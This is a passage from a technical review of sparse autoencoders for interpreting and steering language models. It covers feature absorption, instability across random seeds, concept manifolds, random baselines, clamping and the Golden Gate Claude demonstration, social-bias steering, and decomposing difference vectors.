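Both solutions rebuild the activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss under either penalty. The encoder can do this by giving the L latent a weight of −1 along f_lion, which cancels the latent's response to "lion" without changing its response to "lamp". The L latent now responds to words that start with L, except "lion". Its strongest examples all fit its label, so a researcher who reads only those will miss the exception. Someone who switches the latent off to hide first letters from the model will leave the first-letter information for "lion" in place.

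Matryoshka training discourages this. Suppose the L latent is in the smallest nested group, which must reconstruct the activation alone, and the "lion" latent is not. If the L latent doesn't fire on "lion", that group's reconstruction gets worse. Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method considerably reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Training still favors absorption between two latents in the same group, though, and the method does not ensure that an attribute ends up in few latents, as the 3,654 in the RAVEL test show.

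### Why a wider SAE does not settle the list

For a large enough SAE to find the model's true features, its list of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Atomic means that no feature on the list breaks down into simpler ones.

To test whether SAEs were complete, they trained eight on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent tended to improve reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Adding a latent with a similarity above 0.7 to one of them tended to make reconstruction worse because the SAE then counted the same information twice, but such latents could replace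 their counterparts. Each smaller SAE they examined was missing information that a larger one had captured.

Making an SAE wider does not make its latents atomic either. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at once, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. A wide SAE has room for all nine, and using them lowers its sparsity penalty, even when the model represents colour and shape independently.

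To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which resembled latents in smaller SAEs. These parts may not be the true atoms, though, since they could depend on the second SAE's width and sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task. That is sensible advice for using SAEs as a tool, but it means no longer treating the latents as a fixed inventory of the model's features.

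### What changes with the random seed

A more direct test is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed.

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any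 of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained with different seeds, shared 30% of them.

The unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but some were quite interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it from the other seed activated on small groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find.

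How much this matters depends on what the unstable latents do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This is less instability than Paulo and Belrose found, though the models, layers and widths differ. The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction far less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

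Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span largely the same part of activation space. The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show how this can happen. If the activations fill the plane evenly, the same three directions turned by 60 degrees reconstruct them equally well. Yet the closest pair across the two sets has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. In a synthetic test with known features, those confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did. Some unstable latents may arise in other ways, but the result makes it unlikely that unstable latents are just noise.

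Design choices also affect stability. In the same GPT-2 setting, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. More training reduced instability, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Little of this shows up in standard scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that met the strict matching rule was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million. Label scores did not rise consistently with more data and fell in several settings. So two SAEs can score equally well on a benchmark while their latents differ,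 which matters to anyone who wants to study or edit a particular latent.

### When a feature is a curve

Some features have no single direction in the model for an SAE to find, which makes the SAE's dependence on seed and width matter more. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Locating a day on the circle takes two numbers, because projecting the circle onto any single line puts days from opposite sides on top of each other.

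In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find manifolds for days, colours, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface of few dimensions inside the much larger activation space. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses the curved arrangement of days.

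An SAE could represent the circle of days in several ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the plane of the circle. The same latents are active on every day, and their values give the position.
- Shattering: each latent covers one stretch of the circle, such as a single day, and is silent elsewhere.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping stretches, so no small group accounts for the circle.

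Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is a sign of dilution. When the manifold was years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that followed the decade. Both kinds are easy to label, but neither shows that years form a continuous line in time.

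This offers a geometric explanation for the seed problem, since there are many equally good ways to cover a circle with short pieces. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from reading latents one at a time, when only the group carries the meaning. Their argument supports the view that SAEs capture meaningful information, but it undermines the usual practice of labeling one latent and then editing it.

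Latents that belong to the same manifold can be grouped, but not reliably. They did not have similar decoder directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered colours, temperature and political bias without labels. But a latent often responds to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround.

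### Do SAEs beat random ones?

If a high label score reflects something the model has learned, it should disappear in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the latents still received plausible automatic labels. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a latent for a word or a group of words without the transformer being trained.

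Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and added their measure of stability. Labels for the random network could again score highly, but the share of its latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, while the trained network kept a large stable set. Measuring stability can therefore help distinguish the two networks when label scores don't, although a stable latent can still be a "blue square".

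In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each 100-dimensional activation combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

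Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Its true features are unknown, so they compared normally trained SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline froze its decoder directions at random values, and another froze its encoder weights at random values. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token.

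| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on probing. The SAE whose decoder was near its random starting values scored 0.88 on automatic labels, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

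Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. No single baseline comes close on every metric. In their significance tests across layers and models, the trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Training can keep a direction at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still move it to a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. That is a large change, since two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

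The criticism of the tests still holds. A dictionary of fixed random directions does nearly as well as a trained one at single-latent probing, presumably because its encoder is still trained and because, among 73,728 latents, almost any concept will have one that tracks it. A new SAE ought to clearly beat baselines like this one before anyone treats its benchmark scores as evidence of real features.

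### Does the model use the latents?

A latent may track a concept that the model represents but hardly uses at that point. Researchers usually choose latents by how closely their activity follows some behaviour, and then edit them in the hope of changing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the choice and the edit can come apart. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. (Guo and colleagues selected the example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the gap and doesn't measure it.)

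Their wider test covered four pairs of models and SAEs. For each latent, they predicted in two ways how removing it would change the log-probability of the answer. One prediction used a linear fit between the latent's activity and that log-probability across ordinary prompts, and the other used the gradient, which gives the model's local sensitivity to a small change in the activation. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the linear fit in 17–35%. The linear fit probably fell below 50% in part because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that were active earlier.

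Correlations measured on ordinary prompts cannot always predict the effect of an edit. Those prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. If an edit pushes the activation in a direction in which they do not vary, no statistic computed from the prompts determines the result. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed from the model itself, but they are reliable only for small edits.

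Hoang and colleagues found few latents with one consistent effect, partly because latents play different roles. They distinguish latents tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, from latents tied to an operation, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Removing a copying latent lowers the score of whichever word was due to be copied, so its effects are spread across many words. Latents for facts had more orderly effects, but these usually spanned several directions. The model may well use both kinds, even though neither simply raises or lowers one output.

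### Simple probes and the case for discovery

The strongest practical evidence against SAEs comes from probing, a task that should suit them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. Its input can be either the raw activations or the SAE's latents. If the latents are concepts, they should help most when labelled examples are few or unreliable, because a probe that uses them needs to learn less from the examples.

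Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples that differed from the training examples. Probes on SAE latents did best on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on raw activations did better than probes on SAE latents, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. It still continued some work on SAEs, releasing Gemma Scope 2 that December. In AxBench, SAEs also did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts.

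These results are not very surprising. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. The latents could still have made the concept easier to find, but training on labels already helps the probe find it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues answered the negative results in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained to detect a concept nobody has thought of. On this view, the probing tests measure how well SAEs detect known concepts, for which better tools exist, but not how well they discover unknown ones, which only an unsupervised method can do. Bhalla and colleagues made a small discovery of this kind in the manifold study. Besides the groups they already knew about,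 they found one that tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

The reply is persuasive but incomplete. Discovery doesn't require a unique or complete list of features, because a suggestion can be valuable even if another seed would have produced a different one. But researchers still need a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a convincing label is weak evidence when a random network can also yield one. Checking which latents reappear when the SAE is retrained with other seeds is a better filter. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained an SAE built from them, which explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE. A researcher can then collect labelled examples of the concept a surviving latent suggests and test how the model responds to an edit. But those examples would also be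 enough to train a probe or compute a difference vector.

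## How is a model steered with sparse autoencoder latents?

A trained SAE already has a direction for each latent, so a researcher who trusts a latent's label can steer with that direction instead of collecting the examples needed for a difference vector. The usual method is clamping, which holds one latent at a chosen value while the model runs.

### Clamping, step by step

Jørgensen and Hansen use the procedure of Templeton and colleagues and apply it at every token. To clamp latent f to the value a at one layer:

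1. Encode the activation x to get the code z.
2. Decode z to get the rebuilt activation x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Set entry f of the code to a and leave the other entries alone.
4. Decode the altered code.
5. Add e back and pass the result on to the rest of the model.

Step 5 keeps the part of the activation that the SAE can't rebuild. Without this step, the model's predictions would get worse even if the clamp changed nothing.

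The result is simpler than the procedure suggests. The decoder computes a weighted sum of decoder directions, so changing one weight from z_f to a changes the sum by (a − z_f)d_f, where d_f is the latent's decoder direction. The altered code therefore decodes to

x̂ + (a − z_f)d_f

and adding e = x − x̂ gives

x + (a − z_f)d_f

The edit does not depend on the other latents or the reconstruction error. Clamping adds a vector to the activation, as steering with a difference vector does, but the size of the added vector depends on the input. With a = 10, the edit adds 10d_f where the latent is inactive, adds 3d_f where its value is 7, and subtracts 2d_f where its value is 12.

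| Edit | Added to the activation | Where latent f is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Add a difference vector v | βv | βv |
| Clamp latent f to a | (a − z_f)d_f | a·d_f |
| Remove latent f (clamp it to 0) | −z_f d_f | nothing |
| Multiply latent f by c | (c − 1)z_f d_f | nothing |

Clamping partly avoids the problem that a difference vector pushes an already polite activation as hard as a rude one, because the size of its push depends on how active the latent already is. But most latents are inactive on most tokens, and clamping an inactive latent to a given value always adds the same vector. The dependence on the input matters more for removal, which changes a token's activation only if the latent is active on it. Apart from this dependence, steering with a latent can be more precise than steering with a difference vector only if d_f is a better direction than v.

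Clamping also doesn't guarantee that the edited activation will encode to the chosen value. With the three directions 120 degrees apart, the input (2, 0) has the code (2, 0, 0). Clamping latent 2 to 1 moves the activation to (1.5, 0.87), which encodes to (1.5, 0, 0). Latent 2 is still zero because the edit was only enough to cancel the interference from latent 1. Interference is weaker in thousands of dimensions, but it is one reason a value can't be chosen from the formula alone. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2 9B and picked the best one for each latent.

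### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that turning up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Anthropic then put the steered model online for anyone to try. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model that involved pouring warm chocolate over the bridge, and noted that the demonstration seemed to have ended after about 24 hours.

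The demonstration is good evidence that this latent's effect matched its label, and nobody had to collect examples about bridges to find the direction. It is weaker evidence of fine control, because the bridge came up in answers to most questions, relevant or not. This is expected when nearly the same vector is added at nearly every token. Turner and colleagues had already used a difference vector to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings.

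### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested the method quantitatively on 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, most of them with labels about social bias, political ideology or neutrality. The team steered by adding a latent's decoder direction multiplied by a "steering factor", and tried nine factors between −20 and 20.

At each setting, they measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. They measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and political leaning with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

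For all 29 latents, steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on ability, while accuracy fell steeply outside that range. In one example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a latent for awareness of gender bias at factor 5, it gave one ending with "she" and commented that nursing is a mostly female profession. At factor 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

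Within the safe range, steering with several latents had the effects their labels suggest. Steering with the anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and steering with the latent for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the study describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease. Steering with a latent for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ.

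Other effects were hard to predict from the latents' labels. Raising the latent for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion latent raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it didn't appear to be active on text about immigration. A latent about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

Prompting can cause these side effects too. Durmus and colleagues also tried five prompts that told Claude what to think about abortion, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% across the prompts. Opinions on the two subjects often go together in political writing, so some of the spillover may reflect associations that the model has learned. The study did not test difference vectors, so it doesn't show whether SAE latents have fewer side effects than difference vectors. It also sampled only ten answers per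 question, which makes its estimates of small effects unreliable.

Adding a constant to a latent's value can push activations into states that the model never normally produces. Anthropic suggested multiplying the value as one alternative, as in the last row of the table, but the study did not test it.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The steered model refused none of the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Wallace concluded that SAEs may help identify where a clinical model relies improperly on demographics, but that steering with them does little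 to reduce the bias on realistic tasks.

### Why a latent that detects a concept may not produce it

Researchers usually label a latent by the texts that activate it, and the encoder determines which texts those are. Steering uses the latent's decoder direction, and its effect depends on how later layers process that direction. Standard SAE training rewards only sparsity and accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't ensure that the effect of steering matches the label.

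Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two sides separately. They start with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they take the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the latent's expected tokens.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. A high score means the latent responds to the same words its direction seems to promote.

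The output score measures what happens when the latent is turned up. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering, and each time find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, t. They then compute

P = (1 − rank(t)/|V|) · p(t)

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Any token with a sizeable probability ranks near the top of a very large vocabulary, so the first factor is close to 1. The output score is therefore roughly the highest probability that steering gives to any of the expected tokens.

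Their edit differs slightly from clamping. It adds s·a_max to the latent's value, where a_max is the largest latent value in the current code and s is 10 when they compute the score. It also leaves out the reconstruction error, so the model receives x̂ + s·a_max·d_f.

Two latents from Gemma 2 show why the distinction matters. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and carries information to later layers about the word the model has just read. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, helps determine the next word. Its expected tokens are "hair" and its variants, and it has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

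This pattern held generally in a sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations per latent and counted how often the expected tokens appeared. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Filtering also raised the average for late latents from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4, so a preference for late layers does not fully explain the gain.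 Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same filter in their reply to AxBench.

This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same 20 tokens. It is still useful for showing that an effect on one neutral prompt carries over to others, but it can't identify latents for behaviours such as honesty that have no characteristic words.

Latents in late layers can also need a much larger steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searched for the strength at which each latent takes effect. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents in layer 20 needed more than the largest strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. Arad and colleagues scale each latent's steering strength to the largest latent value in the code, which may hide this difference between layers.

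### Choosing latents by their causal effect

The output score covers only a latent's expected tokens. A more general approach is to estimate how an edit would change whatever output the researcher cares about. Guo and colleagues do this with attribution:

attribution = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

F is the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer, and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the activations. Δ is the edit, a small multiple of d_f for steering and −z_f d_f for removal. If F rises by 0.2 per unit moved along d_f, moving half a unit should raise it by about 0.1. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

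They compared attribution with discovery scores, which measure how closely a latent's activity follows a behaviour on ordinary prompts. Besides the removal tests described earlier, they steered with individual latents in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included naming capitals and languages, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

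For small pushes, attribution predicted the change almost exactly. A linear fit between the latent's activity and the output predicted effects typically 130 to 400 times too large, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues had picked these latents for their large fitted slopes, so some overestimation was likely, but selection alone does not explain such a large gap well. A slope measured on ordinary prompts also includes the influence of everything else that varies with the latent, whereas steering changes only the activation along d_f.

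Attribution was also better for choosing latents. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers looked for the latent with the largest steering effect among those that a statistical importance test had selected. Attribution ranked it first in 16 cases, the importance test in 3 and the fitted slope in 1. The push was as large as the latent's highest observed value. At five times that size, attribution was wrong by more than half for most latents, so strong steering still requires running the edit and checking the output.

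These tests measure how much a latent changes one answer but not its side effects, so the latent with the largest effect is not necessarily the most precise one for steering.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions were close to a trained probe's tended to work about equally well, even when the usual ranking would have left some of them out. This is expected if an SAE splits a concept across several latents, and it is a reason to steer with more than one.

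### Latents without a fixed effect

Clamping always moves the activation along the same decoder direction, but the later layers can turn that movement into different outputs on different prompts.

Hoang and colleagues found few latents with one consistent effect. They tested a latent by removing it in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If removing the latent always had the same kind of effect, these lists of changes, treated as vectors, would point in roughly the same direction.

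About 10,600 latents tied to a city's country, across three SAEs, had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of them had effects that pointed in one direction. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and the effects of the rest had no simple pattern.

Latents tied to operations were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 of them from tasks such as copying, translating and applying a rule given in the prompt, and only three had effects in a single direction. Yet the model's accuracy could depend heavily on these latents. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model must label a new list. Removing nine latents of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

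Both results come from removing latents at one layer, and a strong positive clamp might have more uniform effects. Latents near the end of the model may also be more consistent, since Arad and colleagues found high output scores there. Still, a latent can have a clear label and a large effect without being a reliable control.

### Does sparsity itself reduce side effects?

If sparse codes separate concepts, moving a code towards one concept should disturb others less. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on the code. In each pair, one used the usual L1 penalty and the other used L2, the sum of squares, which shrinks large entries but does little to push small ones to zero.

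The autoencoders were trained on attention queries, the vectors that each attention head uses to look up information at other positions, rather than on the residual stream. The models were versions of Qwen3 4B, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to find a path through a grid described in text. The goal of steering was to make the path short, long or safe (away from walls).

For each kind of path k, they averaged the codes of examples to get a centre c_k. They then moved a new code z in small steps that increased

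P(target) = exp(−‖z − c_target‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − c_k‖²)

The gradient of log P(target), which determines each step, works out to

2 Σ_k P(k)(c_target − c_k)

Each term is a difference between two averages, so this method also steers with difference vectors. It computes them from codes instead of activations and weights them according to the input.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured side effects as drift, the change in the code's distance from the centres of the other two kinds of path. The code approached the target about equally well with either penalty, but drift was larger with L2 for all three targets in all three models. At the stronger of two penalty settings, drift with L2 was up to 4.9 times as large as with the other penalty.

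This is direct evidence that sparsity helps, but only inside the autoencoder. Each autoencoder has its own code space, and less drift there need not mean fewer side effects in the model's answers. A second comparison measured the effect on answers when the same optimization was applied either to SAE codes or directly to the queries. Across the three models and three targets, using the SAE raised the success rate by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but it reduced the share of invalid paths by 0.5 to 6.6 points. The SAE codes were also wider than the queries, with 256 or 512 entries instead of 96 or 128, so sparsity may not explain all of the improvement.

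Sparser SAEs are not necessarily better for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that both the sparser and the less sparse Gemma Scope SAEs can be used. They rated the steered text on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept, so their test could have missed subtler side effects like the shift in opinions on immigration.

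## Can a sparse autoencoder explain or improve a difference vector?

Steering with a single latent gives up the main strength of a difference vector, which is that it comes from examples of the behaviour itself. Several groups have tried to combine the two methods. A difference vector has as many entries as an activation, so an SAE from the same layer can take it as input. If the SAE returned a short list of labelled latents, a researcher could see which features the vector combines and remove any that don't belong, such as the longer answers that came with politeness in the earlier example.

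### Feeding the vector straight into the SAE

Early attempts to decompose steering vectors with an SAE gave mixed results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024). Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried it in GPT-2 XL and found that only some of the active latents fitted the steered behaviour. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried it with task vectors, which steer a model towards a task such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors the SAE rebuilt worked much worse than the originals.

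To find out why, Mayne and colleagues computed a difference vector for corrigibility at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE. They then encoded a vector of zeros. That vector contains no information about anything, so any latent that is active on it must owe its value to the SAE's biases. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors:

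| Latent | Value on the corrigibility vector | Value on the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Latents 4888 and 15603 also ranked highest for six other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, so looking up their labels would reveal almost nothing about any of the seven vectors.

The biases are large because a model's activations contain components that hardly change from one text to the next, and training adjusts the encoder's biases to cancel them. Suppose every activation is near −10 along one latent's encoder direction, and the latent's bias is 10. If the positive examples are at −9 and the negative ones at −10, the latent's value is 1 on the positive examples and 0 on the negative ones. The difference vector's component in this direction is also 1, because the subtraction removes the constant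 part. But the encoder still adds its bias, so the latent's value is 1 + 10 = 11 on the difference vector and 10 on the zero vector.

Difference vectors are also much shorter than activations, but scaling them up to a normal length doesn't correct the reading, because it doesn't restore the −10 that the bias normally cancels. In the example, multiplying the vector by 10 gives a reading of 10 + 10 = 20, which is even further from the correct difference of 1.

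A separate problem is that an SAE's latents can't go below zero, so the encoder can't represent the vector's negative components. If a latent has the value 3 on every negative example and 0 on every positive one, the vector should contain −3 times that latent's direction, but the encoder returns 0 and the latent looks irrelevant. For each of seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 latents whose average values differed most between the two sets of examples. Between 44 and 58 were more active on the negative examples, so direct encoding hides roughly half of the largest differences.

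A negative component can even make the SAE attribute the vector to the wrong latent. In the corrigibility data, latent 14004 was strongly active on negative examples only, while latent 3517 was rarely active on either set. Their directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving away from latent 14004's direction means moving towards latent 3517's. If the directions have length 1, the encoder matches the decoder and there are no biases, then −3 times latent 14004's direction gives latent 3517 an activation of −3 × −0.82 = 2.46.

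Other algorithms can skip the encoder and search directly for a few decoder directions that add up to the vector. This avoids the problem with biases, but the algorithm must still choose between subtracting one latent and adding its near-opposite, and there may be no single right answer. For example, two latents could have exactly opposite directions, and a difference vector could move activations by 2 in the second latent's direction. Adding the vector lowers the first latent to 1 if it starts at 3, but raises the second to 2 if both start at zero. Mayne and colleagues therefore suggest that what a difference vector means may depend on the activation it is added to.

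### Encoding the examples first

A better way to use the SAE is to encode each example separately, average the codes within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The SAE then receives only activations, and the differences can be negative. Mayne and colleagues proposed this method but left testing it to future work.

This method has an exact relation to the ordinary difference vector. Each activation equals its rebuilt version plus the reconstruction error:

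x = W_dec z + b_dec + e

Averaging over the positive examples and over the negative ones gives

μ₊ = W_dec z̄₊ + b_dec + ē₊

μ₋ = W_dec z̄₋ + b_dec + ē₋

where a bar marks an average. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias:

v = W_dec(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

The raw difference vector equals the decoded difference in average SAE codes plus the difference in average reconstruction errors. This holds for any SAE, even an untrained one, so the identity alone doesn't show that the decomposition is meaningful.

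In the politeness example, the average activations were (2, 1.5) and (0, 0.5). An SAE with one latent for politeness and one for answer length would give a code difference of 2 for politeness and 1 for length, with no error. A researcher could set the length difference to zero and steer with (2, 0), without collecting better-matched examples. This correction would not be possible if the SAE had learned a single latent for replies that are both polite and long.

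The identity also limits what an SAE can contribute. Keeping every latent and the error term returns the original vector, and dropping only the error term removes what the SAE fails to rebuild, which might be noise or part of the behaviour. Any further improvement has to come from dropping some latents or changing their weights. Dropping latents is risky when an SAE has split a concept into many narrow ones, because the few that remain may leave out much of the concept.

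### Language control with every latent kept

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses this method to steer which language a model answers in, and keeps every latent. For each of 21 languages, the researchers averaged the SAE codes of sentences in that language and subtracted the average for the other languages. While the model ran, they added a multiple of this difference to each token's code, decoded the sum and added back the reconstruction error. By the same algebra as for clamping, this adds β(v − (ē₊ − ē₋)) to the activation, so they steered with the raw difference vector minus the error term.

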